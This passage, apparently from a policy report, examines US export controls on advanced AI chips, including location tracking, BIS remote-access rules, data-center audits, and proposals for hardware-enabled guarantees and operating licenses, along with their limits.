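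According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for the chips then fell in China and rose in neighboring countries, where companies built data centers to serve Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced US AI chips.

Import figures show where chips went but not who used them, and smugglers probably sent some of these chips on to China. It can be hard to tell rental from smuggling, as with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Such a company could rent chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers or secretly ship them the chips, and its import records would look the same. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026. A location check might have helped find chips that left Megaspeed's data centers, but not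 customers in China who used the chips that stayed.

### Chinese-owned companies outside China

A Chinese company may also own chips abroad through a subsidiary. If the subsidiary installs them in Malaysia, a location check will correctly place them there. Exporters have needed a license to sell chips to such a subsidiary since November 17, 2023, because its ultimate parent is in China.

In 2025 exporters became unsure whether this requirement still applied. That January, BIS had moved the requirement for some of the chips to a different section of the regulations as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. In May it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains that BIS did not mean to suspend the older requirement, but the announcement caused confusion across the industry. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License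 Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirms that exporters still need the license.

It is unclear how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in the meantime. NewsX's *Why US Suddenly Blocked Nvidia AI Chips From Reaching Chinese Firms Worldwide* (2026) cites one unnamed industry source who estimated hundreds of thousands. It also quotes Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, as saying Chinese companies had been buying the chips, "very likely at scale". These statements are weak evidence for any particular number.

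Trump administration officials disputed that the rules had ever had a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that lawyers also saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction. Both groups may be right about the law, but exporters who believed BIS had suspended the requirement could still have sold the chips.

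Data centers that received chips without the required license can keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026). FDD infers from this that US firms had made unlawful sales. That is plausible, although BIS may only have been allowing for the possibility of such sales.

A chip registry could help find these chips if it recorded each owner's ultimate parent company. Someone would have to keep those entries up to date, because a Chinese company can buy a Malaysian cloud firm without moving any servers.

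### Rules about users instead of places

BIS's November 2026 rule is the main attempt so far to control who uses the chips. It contains two tests for data centers outside the United States, including those run by US companies.

Under the new test, a data center can provide Chinese and other covered companies with up to 12 million TPP of computing power without a license. BIS adds up the computing power available to all such customers and counts data centers that share workloads as one. Under the other test, which is BIS's interpretation of the 2023 rule, a supplier also needs a license if a covered company is the data center's main remote user, with more than 50 percent of its computing power.

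The two tests catch different rentals. The examples below use National Law Review's figure of 15,832 TPP for an H100 and assume that the data center has only one covered customer:

| H100s in the data center | H100s rented to a Chinese company | Share of the data center | TPP provided | License needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Yes, because of the 50 percent test |
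| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 31.7 million | Yes, because of the 12 million TPP test |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 7.9 million | No |

A Chinese company could therefore rent 500 H100s from each of ten large, unlinked data centers without triggering either test. It could not use all 5,000 together for one training run, because data centers that share a workload count as linked. But it could still run many smaller jobs, or make a finished model available to users.

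BIS maintains that the 50 percent test has applied since 2023, and it encourages companies that violated it to come forward. National Law Review predicts that this position will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia, because they had apparently been renting and providing computing power lawfully.

BIS's powers come from a law about exports, reexports and in-country transfers. To fit the new control into that law, BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer, even if the chip doesn't move. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. The law firm notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to regulate that access.

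The *Remote Access Security Act*, a U.S. congressional bill, would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's use of a US-controlled item over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determined that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill would not itself ban any rentals. Commerce would have to write the rules and keep two congressional committees informed, but would not need their approval.

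The definition does not require the item to be abroad, so the bill appears to cover chips in the United States too. The November rule does not cover those chips, so a Chinese company could rent 2,000 H100s in Texas without the data center needing a license under that rule. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

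The AI Overwatch Act is mainly about chip exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42–2 in January (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version on April 30, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). Under a version described in July by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the Commerce Department could license exports of less advanced AI chips only after certifying that the exports would not give unauthorized parties remote access.

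The version that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach to the annual defense bill also includes provisions to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips in overseas data centers, according to Eastland. Lau and colleagues describe its restrictions as a permanent ban on sales of the most advanced chips to China and on remote access to them, while Eastland reports a ban on sales for at least 18 months.

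### Finding out who rents the computing power

All these rules depend on someone identifying the customers behind cloud accounts. Under the November rule, BIS expects a chip seller to obtain the data center's KYC records, including checks on who directly or indirectly owns its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

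Suppose a company founded six months ago in Singapore wants to rent 2,000 H100s from a data center in Thailand. The data center can look up the company's registration, trace its recorded owners and see which bank account pays the bills. If the records are accurate, these checks will show whether the company is a subsidiary of a Chinese AI company. They are much less likely to show whether a Singaporean-owned company is training a model for a Chinese client.

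Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the November rule also covers this kind of intermediary. The data center therefore has to ask who its customer's customers are, although it has no contract with them and may have only its customer's word for who they are. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warns that signed statements alone may not be enough to resolve a red flag. Customers in China may also be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them.

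A data center can also compare a customer's declared use with its line of business. If a furniture shop rents 2,000 H100s to plan its deliveries, the data center should ask questions. But an online retailer could plausibly claim to be building a recommender system while using the chips to train a language model. BIS exempts recommender systems only if customers use them exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and a customer's line of business does not show whether it meets this condition.

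An auditor can use billing records and the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips to measure how much computing power each customer receives. Suppose a Chinese customer is billed for 600,000 H100-hours in a 30-day month. The month has 720 hours, so the customer used an average of 833 H100s, more than the 757 that BIS's threshold allows.

A customer can also exceed the threshold while its monthly average stays below it. If the customer used 2,000 H100s for one week and none for the rest of the month, the bill would be for 336,000 chip-hours, an average of 467 H100s. The threshold applies to the computing power the customer can access, so the auditor needs to know the largest number of chips the customer had available at once.

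A dishonest operator could leave a customer out of the logs. To test for this, the auditor could count the chips and check the electricity meter. A hall with 2,000 H100s has 1.44 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the logs account for only 700,000 of those hours but the hall ran near full power all month, the operator needs to explain the difference. Malaysia may soon have some of this data. Its trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

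Electricity use can show that the chips were busy, and accurate logs can show which account used them and for how long, but neither can show whether the customer was training a recommender system or a military model. Finding that out would require examining the workload itself, either through the data center or with a check built into the chip.

### Why location still matters

A chip's location affects what officials can do if they find a problem. A data center in Malaysia can close a customer's account the same day. Data centers already providing Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold must get a license by about February 17, 2027, to continue, and BIS can restrict future chip exports to any that continue without one. US officials can also work with local authorities, as they did with Singapore's authorities when inspecting Megaspeed.

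Officials have far fewer options if the chips are at a military institute in Shenzhen. Inspectors and auditors cannot enter without Chinese cooperation, a US court has no practical way to seize the chips, and there is no cloud company to cut off the user. Officials therefore still have good reason to keep chips out of China, even though a chip elsewhere may be serving a Chinese customer.

BIS has also kept rules based on location, including the new license requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries that it regards as diversion risks. Holland & Knight add that exporters need a license for the United Arab Emirates, unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved companies.

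A Chinese company that has trained a model on rented chips can download it and run it in China, even after its rental account is closed. Cutting off access is therefore more useful against a company that needs rented chips every day to serve its users than against one that needs them for a single training run.

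## How could a chip check compliance itself, without being tracked?

A device attached to a chip could directly examine what the chip computes, which billing records and electricity meters cannot show. David "davidad" Dalrymple, a researcher at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), developed this idea as the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, presented it to funders and engineers in August 2024.

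The memo argues that a country is unlikely to limit its own AI development unless it is confident that its rivals can't secretly exceed the same limit, and that punishing a violation afterwards may be too late if the result is a catastrophe. It therefore proposes fitting every powerful AI chip with a device that would make violations technically impossible. One rule might cap the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure how much computation went into a model. Others might require a license for computations above a certain size, or safety tests during large training runs. Because each device would check the rules locally and privately, the memo claims, governments would no longer need chip registries, geolocation "or even human inspections".

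### Why location would stop mattering

The memo states this conclusion in one sentence. The reasoning behind it seems to have four steps:

1. Officials track chips in order to infer who uses them and for what.
2. A trustworthy device on the chip can examine the computation itself, so nobody has to infer it.
3. The device can block a computation that breaks a rule, or certify one that follows it, in any building in any country.
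4. Officials who want to enforce a rule about computations therefore don't need to know where the chip is.

Suppose governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP without permission. A retailer in Shenzhen could train a small recommender system on chips fitted with the device, because it would stay far below the limit. If a company rented such chips in Kuala Lumpur for a much larger training run, the device would stop the run at 10²⁵ FLOP. A location check would have flagged the retailer and cleared the company. The device would handle both cases correctly without requiring either business to disclose an address.

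This works only for rules that a device can apply to the computation itself. A device could enforce a cap on training but not a ban on supplying the Chinese military, because a calculation looks the same whoever ordered it. Most current US rules concern buyers and users, so a government that replaced tracking with flexHEGs would also have to change what it prohibits. It would also have to ensure that every powerful chip had a device. Aarne and Petrie (2025) conclude in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that this would itself require oversight of chip factories and a registry.

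Dalrymple also wanted to protect owners from governments. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes his original version, in which the device would send nothing back to any authority and the rules would restrict what later rules could demand. A future government could not, for example, add a requirement that chips report on their owners.

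### The guarantee processor

The main part of a flexHEG is the guarantee processor, a small computer between the AI chip and the rest of the data center. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose that all instructions and data entering the AI chip pass through a checkpoint called an interlock. The guarantee processor can then read what is about to run, compare it with the rules and block it if it breaks them.

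A chip maker could build the interlock into the chip, where it would be hardest to remove, but that would take years. Petrie and Aarne suggest starting with the network card, a replaceable part that connects a server to the others in a data center. Messages between servers already pass through it, and it can read the AI chip's memory. It also handles relatively little traffic. They roughly estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends toward the network would take the equivalent of 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power, compared with about 3 percent for the faster links between neighboring chips and 11 percent for the chip's exchanges with its own memory. A network card would miss the traffic on those faster links.

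Reading one chip's instructions reveals little about a workload's purpose, because training a language model and ranking products both consist largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. Petrie and Aarne would therefore have the developer's software declare, for each step, which calculation the chip is doing, on which block of data, and where the result goes. Together, the declarations describe the whole workload.

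A dishonest developer might declare one calculation and run another, so the guarantee processor would redo a random sample and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip. If that let it redo one operation in 192, the chance of catching at least one false declaration among *n* would be 1 − (191/192)ⁿ. That is 41 percent for 100 false declarations and 99.5 percent for 1,000. A chip may run about ten such operations a second, so a developer who falsified all of them would almost certainly be caught within two minutes. The developer must not be able to predict which operations the processor will check, just as a data center must not know which serial numbers an inspector will choose.

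Simpler methods exist, but each has drawbacks. Auditors could read detailed logs of every workload, but this would expose the owner's secrets. Software could infer the type of workload from power use, memory use and network traffic, but it would sometimes block lawful work, and a determined developer could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed.

### Counting a cluster as one machine

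A large training run uses thousands of chips, and the run can exceed a limit even if each chip stays within it, so the guarantee processors have to combine their counts. They first set up encrypted links, so that a chip accepts data only from approved devices. Whenever one chip sends results to another, its guarantee processor attaches a log of the FLOP that each contributing chip has done so far. The receiving processor updates its own log with any higher numbers.

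The log has to list each chip separately. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. With separate entries, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a log covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

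A developer could still try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it into another cluster as if it were new data. One defense is to require an auditor to vouch for large amounts of outside data, and another is to delay loading it. If each run were limited to 10²⁶ FLOP and outside data were delayed by three months, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ FLOP through ten restarts would need at least 30 months.

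The same log could help enforce BIS's November 2026 rule on linked data centers. If a customer split a training run among ten data centers, the chips' logs would show that all ten had contributed to the same model.

### The secure enclosure

The guarantee processor would be useless if an owner could disconnect it, so it shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and the chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne describe enclosure walls containing a fine electrical mesh. Breaking the mesh with a drill or probe changes its electrical properties, which sensors measure continuously. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, and sudden changes in temperature or voltage. A battery keeps the sensors running when the server has no power.

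If the sensors detect a break-in, the device erases its secret keys, so it can no longer sign certificates. It can also destroy the chip by releasing a surge of electricity from charged capacitors, or by permanently connecting thousands of tiny switches that must stay open for the chip to work. The flexHEG memo suggests nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperatures. A battery-powered circuit would keep it from igniting. If the battery ran down, the nanothermite would ignite, so an attacker could not get around it by waiting for the battery to die. An owner whose battery failed by accident would also lose the chip.

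The enclosure also has to let heat out. One Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts, so air or liquid must pass through the walls without leaving a gap for a probe. Engineers have long built sealed enclosures for the small processors that banks and others use to protect cryptographic keys. Four current products hold the highest US government rating for physical security, and nobody has publicly broken into any of them. But Petrie and Aarne think a national government could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though the cost per device is unknown.

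### Who can change the rules

The guarantee processor runs firmware that contains the current rules, and it installs new firmware only if enough of the approved parties have signed it. If five governments held signing keys and the device required four signatures, no government could tighten or loosen the rules alone, but any two could block a change. Minor adjustments might need fewer signatures than a complete replacement. The signers could also vote to change who signs, so control could later pass from one government to several.

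An owner might decline to install a stricter rule, so the device could stop the chip if its firmware became too old, for instance after three months. In *flexHEG*, a talk to AI security researchers, Dalrymple (2025) proposed updates as often as every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an emergency. The updates could travel over a one-way link that carries data into a data center but not out, so a chip could follow current rules without revealing its location or anything else about itself.

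### A license that runs out

A simpler check needs no guarantee processor. An operating license is a signed permission that expires, and a chip built to require one stops working when it runs out. CNAS (2024) compares it to the keys that unlock commercial software and notes that some companies already use such licenses for hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives a minimal design:

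1. The owner sends the chip's identity number to a regulator, by email if necessary.
2. The regulator signs a small file containing that number, a license number and an allowance of computing.
3. The chip checks the signature, records the license number so that nobody can use it again, and begins counting.
4. When it has used up the allowance, the chip stops until the owner loads another license.

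Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because every chip can count them. His sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second.

A license measured in FLOP is easier to relate to training. Take a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed with 16-bit numbers, and give it a license for 10²¹ FLOP:

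10²¹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

If a company has 10,000 of these chips and receives one license for each, it can do 10²⁵ FLOP in total before it needs new licenses.

Now suppose the regulator learns on day 10 that the company has broken the rules. Its only response is to stop issuing licenses. The 10,000 chips have about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP left in total, enough for another 19 days, after which they all stop, whether they are in Singapore, Shenzhen or both. The regulator needs the chips' identity numbers but not their locations, and it does not have to reach them over a network. A remote "stop" command would be less reliable because the owner could block it, as Petrie and colleagues point out.

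Shorter licenses would reduce the delay but create more work, and they might run into a hardware limit. Petrie suggests recording used licenses in fuses on the chip, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If each license used one bit, a chip would need about 63 bits over five years with 29-day licenses and about 260 with weekly ones. An owner might also save up licenses in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could require proof by attestation that each chip had used its previous license before issuing another.

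A license alone can enforce a regulator's decision about a company, but it gives the regulator no information to base that decision on. A front company in Malaysia could apply for licenses as if it still had its servers, then forward the license files to whoever was running the servers in Shenzhen. Petrie's remedy is to stop issuing licenses for any chips that an inspector finds missing. Licensing makes inspections more powerful because officials can disable chips they cannot find, but someone still has to notice that the chips are gone.

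### What full workload checking adds

A bare license also limits computing regardless of its purpose. Suppose the company in the example renews its licenses for six periods in a row and spends all of them on a single model. The model uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the regulator sees only six routine renewals, just as it would if the company ran thousands of small weather simulations. Guarantee processors with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP per model would stop work on the large model after the first 29 days and let the simulations continue.

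| | Bare operating license | Full workload checking |
|---|---|---|
| What the hardware measures | Total use of each chip | Operations, data and links between chips |
| What it can stop | All work on the chip | A workload that breaks a rule |
| When someone has to make a decision | At every renewal | When the parties set or change the rules |
| What the authority learns | The chip's identity, and whatever it asks applicants | As little as a signed statement of compliance |
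| New hardware | Possibly none for an H100 | A guarantee processor and a secure enclosure |

The two can work together. One possible rule in the memo would require a chip to have a license only for computations above a certain size. The simulations would then run without a license, and the company would apply for one only when it wanted to train the large model. Petrie and colleagues also describe a permanent set of basic permissions that would outlast any license. This would limit a regulator's power over owners, but if the permissions contained a loophole, nobody could reliably close it.

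Other supporters of licensing make more modest claims than the memo. O'Gara and colleagues treat licensing as an option for less trusted buyers, or for a future where AI is more dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect controls in a chip's firmware to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but not to replace export controls completely.

### Why supporters prefer this to tracking

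Tracking may be unacceptable to rival powers. If the United States and China agreed to cap training runs, each would have to give the other a list of its data centers and admit foreign inspectors. The list would reveal how much computing power a country had and where an enemy could attack it. A neutral referee could inspect both countries and report only whether they had complied, but Petrie and colleagues doubt the two countries could agree on one. The device is meant to do the referee's job. Both sides would still have to trust it, so its designs and code would be open for anyone to examine.

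A guarantee processor could protect companies' secrets too, by certifying that a model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train without revealing the exact figure, the training data or the method. Auditors who examine a cloud provider's logs and customer records learn much more. Dalrymple's specification also rules out covert monitoring of owners and allows authorities to stop a computation only under a published policy.

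The rules could also be more precise. A device that examined a workload's structure might be able to tell a recommender system from a language model, so BIS could rely less on what customers declare. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that governments could then allow wider chip exports, since each chip would carry its own restrictions. It compares the technology to the odometer, which made used cars easier to sell because buyers no longer had to take the seller's word for the mileage.

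Automatic checks could run on every chip all the time, which is attractive when BIS has so few officers abroad. How many visits they would save depends on the chip's enclosure. If opening the enclosure destroys the chip, nobody has to inspect it for tampering. A cheaper enclosure that only shows signs of tampering still needs an inspector, and Petrie and Aarne recommend building this type first.

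### What engineers have built

The memo predicted that a concerted research effort could produce "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. It is unclear whether any team had demonstrated the full design by then. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) invited proposals for funded research into whether the devices were feasible. In February 2025, Dalrymple divided the design into six smaller engineering problems and said they were "still not all completely solved".

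Two months later, Petrie and Aarne mentioned an existing flexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use. These measurements are hard to fake without altering the hardware, and they can help identify the type of workload or expose a false declaration. But a guarantee processor would also need other inputs, and the prototype is not evidence that the interlock, the enclosure or the shared counting works.

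Engineers have made more progress with confidential computing, a commercial technology that encrypts data while a chip processes it and can attest to the software that loaded the data. In 2025, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using it to create signed records of how a developer trained a model. Petrie and colleagues also cite a prototype for testing a model without showing the model to the tester or the test questions to the developer. These systems can verify what happened on a chip, but a developer can avoid them by running other software. In April 2025, Nvidia's version worked on only one server at a time, and the company did not claim it could withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

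IFP's estimate of the remaining work suggests that the memo was optimistic. The memo called for every component to reach at least level 7 on the nine-level scale that engineers use to rate a technology's maturity. IFP's essay, which is undated but cites the April 2025 reports, proposes a three-year, $30 million program to reach level 5 or 6, a prototype that works in realistic conditions. A more mature device therefore probably didn't exist when the essay was written.

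Petrie and Aarne estimate that an independent project would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their figures for its parts total 42 to 82 person-years of work, plus at least ten more if the team attempted the harder workload checks. If the parts fitted easily into existing servers, data centers could begin using them within two to four years. Otherwise, chip makers would have to include them in new products. The new chips would displace older ones in the most advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started. A manufacturer that started in January 2027 would reach that point between late 2030 and late 2034, but Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers companies planned to build before 2030.

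An operating license alone could arrive much sooner. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a chip maker could develop a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the most important security features, and a firmware update could add the license to chips that customers have already bought. Without a secure enclosure, though, someone with physical access to the chip might disable the license. In one known type of attack, a brief, precisely timed change in voltage makes a chip accept altered firmware as genuine. Petrie thinks attacks on the hardware might require expensive equipment and be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

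## Would built-in checks really make tracking unnecessary?

The promise in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* holds only if every high-performance AI chip has the device. The device must also leave the factory as designed, withstand its owner's attempts to break it, and detect the workloads that the rules forbid. The rules would have to concern workloads rather than countries. If any of these conditions fails, officials need some form of tracking again.

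### Chips without the device

Chips that companies have already bought have no guarantee processor. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that there were millions of AI chips and knew of no central system for tracking them. The number has probably grown a great deal since then. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips grows by a factor of about 2.3 each year. If that rate has held, it is now about five times what it was in late 2024.

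China alone had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 smuggled ones made up about a third of its AI compute.

If every new chip had the device from tomorrow and total computing power kept growing 2.3 times a year, older chips would provide 43 percent of the total after one year, 19 percent after two and 8 percent after three. But the number of older chips would fall only as they failed or their owners threw them away. At the speed used in the licensing example, 10,000 H100s can do 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, and 10,000 is about 1.5 percent of the estimated number smuggled to China.

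Old chips become less of a concern over time if governments care only about the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates, according to Petrie and Aarne, that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. This obsolescence helps much less with a fixed cap on training, because an H100 that still works in 2031 will do as many operations a second as it does now.

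Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model that takes a month to train on 10,000 H100s today could be trained in the same time on about 1,100 two years from now.

Another partial answer in the memo is that governments could require developers to encrypt their models so that the models run only on chips with the device. This would keep a model trained on controlled chips from running on old ones. But people could still use old chips to train new models or to run models that developers had already published.

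Chips from makers outside the scheme are a separate problem. The US government could require Nvidia and AMD to add the device, but it has no such power over Huawei. Assessments of how many advanced chips China could make differ widely. Ansari cites one researcher who considers China "generations behind" in areas such as extreme-ultraviolet lithography, and another who finds that its chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. A third thinks China is years, if not decades, from making its own supply. None of these assessments gives a production figure, so we can't use them to estimate how much computing power would fall outside the scheme.

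US export officials do not track Huawei's chips inside China today either, so this is not a reason to prefer tracking for export controls. It would matter far more in a treaty between the United States and China to cap training, because each country would want to know how many chips the other was making and whether all of them had the device.

Another gap depends on which chips count as AI chips. According to O'Gara and colleagues, some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming GPUs and connected them for AI training, against the company's terms of service. If only data-center chips had the device, more buyers would have a reason to do this.

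### Adding the device to chips already sold

Engineers could add a guarantee processor and an enclosure to a chip already in use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing these would take one to two years, and manufacturing and installing them another year. Work that began in January 2027 would finish between early 2029 and early 2030. Adding these parts could be quicker than replacing the chips because a guarantee processor can be much less powerful than an AI chip, and so easier to make in large numbers.

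Officials would have to find existing chips before retrofitting them. Scher and Thiergart would use owners' declarations, intelligence work and whistleblowers, which they expect to be less reliable than catching new chips at the factory. Retrofitting would still make tracking easier, because officials would have to find each chip only once instead of following it for years.

Honest owners might agree to retrofit their chips if they got something in return, such as permission to sell them to more customers. A company in Shenzhen with smuggled H100s has no such incentive, so the chips easiest to retrofit are the ones officials worry about least. Barnett also expects some governments to keep chips in military data centers off limits and to stockpile others before restrictions begin.

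Petrie and Aarne favor replacing the network card, but large cloud companies could be reluctant because they already have their own hardware for managing and encrypting network traffic. Replacing that hardware would probably be possible but expensive.

### What an owner can do in private

A chip's owner can study it for years in a private laboratory, so the memo says nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. Dalrymple acknowledged in 2025 that this was the harder part of the design. He thought it was clearly possible for engineers to write software with no exploitable bugs, but described protecting hardware from physical and electromagnetic attacks as "less clearly possible".

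Existing secure hardware gives reason for caution about built-in checks. In a 2026 review, Ansari describes repeated weaknesses in the protected areas of Intel's processors, and recent tests that found flaws in similar technology for smaller devices. The designers of such systems generally do not claim that their products can resist sophisticated physical attacks. Ansari also quotes the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, which found that the security features of Nvidia's H100 chip "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia built these features mainly to keep customers' data separate on shared cloud servers.

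The enclosure is meant to provide this missing protection. Its sensors should detect an intruder before anyone reaches the chip, and engineers can concentrate their defenses on the enclosure instead of strengthening every part inside it. But many chips would share the same design, so a successful attack on one enclosure might work on all of them. Petrie and Aarne also note that researchers broke an older IBM secure processor.

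How much this matters depends on who owns the chip. Ansari considers three kinds of attacker:

- **Companies** that want to avoid a license or a reporting rule would mostly attack the software, and existing techniques can in principle stop them.
- **Well-funded private groups** could carry out some physical attacks with equipment that is commercially available.
- **Governments** with chip-analysis laboratories could open and alter individual chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for them to do this to thousands.

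Petrie and Aarne are less sure about governments. A state that openly abandoned a treaty could assign thousands of experts to the problem and then repeat a successful attack systematically. Its progress would depend on the time and equipment each chip required, and on how many chips survived. If it destroyed nine out of ten chips while opening the enclosures, it would need to start with 100,000 to get 10,000 unrestricted ones.

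Supporters therefore argue that the enclosure does not have to be unbreakable. Petrie and Aarne want breaking the rules to cost more than it is worth to most owners. For treaties, Scher and Thiergart suggest a demanding target in which safeguards make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. They assume that a government might spend billions of dollars to get around the safeguards.

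Ansari would accept a standard under which tampering is possible but leaves evidence, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Somebody then has to look for that evidence, and Ansari suggests inspecting the chips, cutting samples open, and checking a registry for inconsistencies. If the state in the example destroyed 90,000 chips, other governments would notice only if they knew how many it was supposed to have. This standard is more realistic than the memo's, but it requires the inspections and registries that the memo's approach was meant to remove.

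### Who checks that the enclosures are intact?

The case for ending routine inspections depends on an enclosure that reliably destroys the chip if someone opens it. Such an enclosure would be harder to build than one that only shows signs of tampering, and governments would still need a reason to trust it.

Petrie and Aarne include random physical inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers among the safeguards. They point out that a company expecting random visits could safely tamper with only a few chips, which it might report as lost. An inspector would need a list of the company's chips and a record of past losses to notice that too many were missing.

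Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip might instead report on itself by frequently sending an "all OK" signal, with officials investigating any that went silent. This would have the same weakness as remote location checks, because a chip may be silent for many innocent reasons. In a data center where data can enter but not leave, a chip also could not report that its enclosure is intact, yet one of Dalrymple's requirements is that the device should work there.

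Repairs would create more work. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day. Meta traced 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Technicians would not have to open an enclosure each time, but frequent repairs would give a dishonest owner an excuse to open some. One remedy is to put spare chips in each enclosure so it can keep working after a few failures. Another is to supervise the repairs, which requires inspectors or cameras.

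Inspectors would still have less to do than they do now, because they could examine a random sample of enclosures and would not have to work out what each customer was computing.

### Checks at the factory

An enclosure protects a guarantee processor only after someone has installed the enclosure correctly. In a footnote, the memo excludes the work needed before that point, including securing the assembly chain, for example by finding and inspecting chip factories, and tracing components between manufacturing sites.

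The factory may be the best place for a hostile government to attack. Ansari thinks a weakness introduced during design, manufacture or packaging is a more serious threat than attacks on finished chips, because it could affect an entire production run. Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion and propose that governments register the main production sites, monitor the factories, and test finished chips to make sure they have the required device.

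How much checking is needed depends on how the guarantee processor is added to the chip. If it is part of the same piece of silicon, nobody can divert the chip before it has one, but if a second company adds it later, the chip could be diverted in the meantime. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 AI chips and the company that adds the processors receives 98,000. Officials would then have to find the other 2,000, just as they would in an export-control investigation.

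Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to check the guarantee processors themselves. The processors' designers could publish the plans, and inspectors could scan randomly chosen chips to see whether they match the plans. Each device could also contain processors from three manufacturers and use the majority result, so that one faulty or compromised processor could not determine the result alone.

The devices in a cluster also need to verify which other devices are genuine. Petrie and Aarne would give each device a list of every device's public key. Under a treaty, each government that monitored the factories could publish its own list, and anyone could compare the lists. Such a list would be a kind of chip registry, though it would not need to contain owners' names or addresses.

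Supporters can fairly reply that this is a much smaller task than following chips around the world. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories produce the most advanced AI chips, although other companies do further work on them before they reach a data center. Barnett also thinks new production is much easier to track than chips already sold and distributed. The advantage would shrink if many more countries learned to make advanced chips.

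### Rules that depend on a country

A chip can enforce a ban on its use in China only if it can determine its location. The memo lists location as an optional input, which the device might obtain by timing satellite signals.

Dalrymple explains how officials could enforce a rule about a chip's location without learning the location. Satellites would constantly broadcast signed signals, and an antenna would pass them to the device over a one-way link. The chip could then refuse to run in China without telling anybody where it was.

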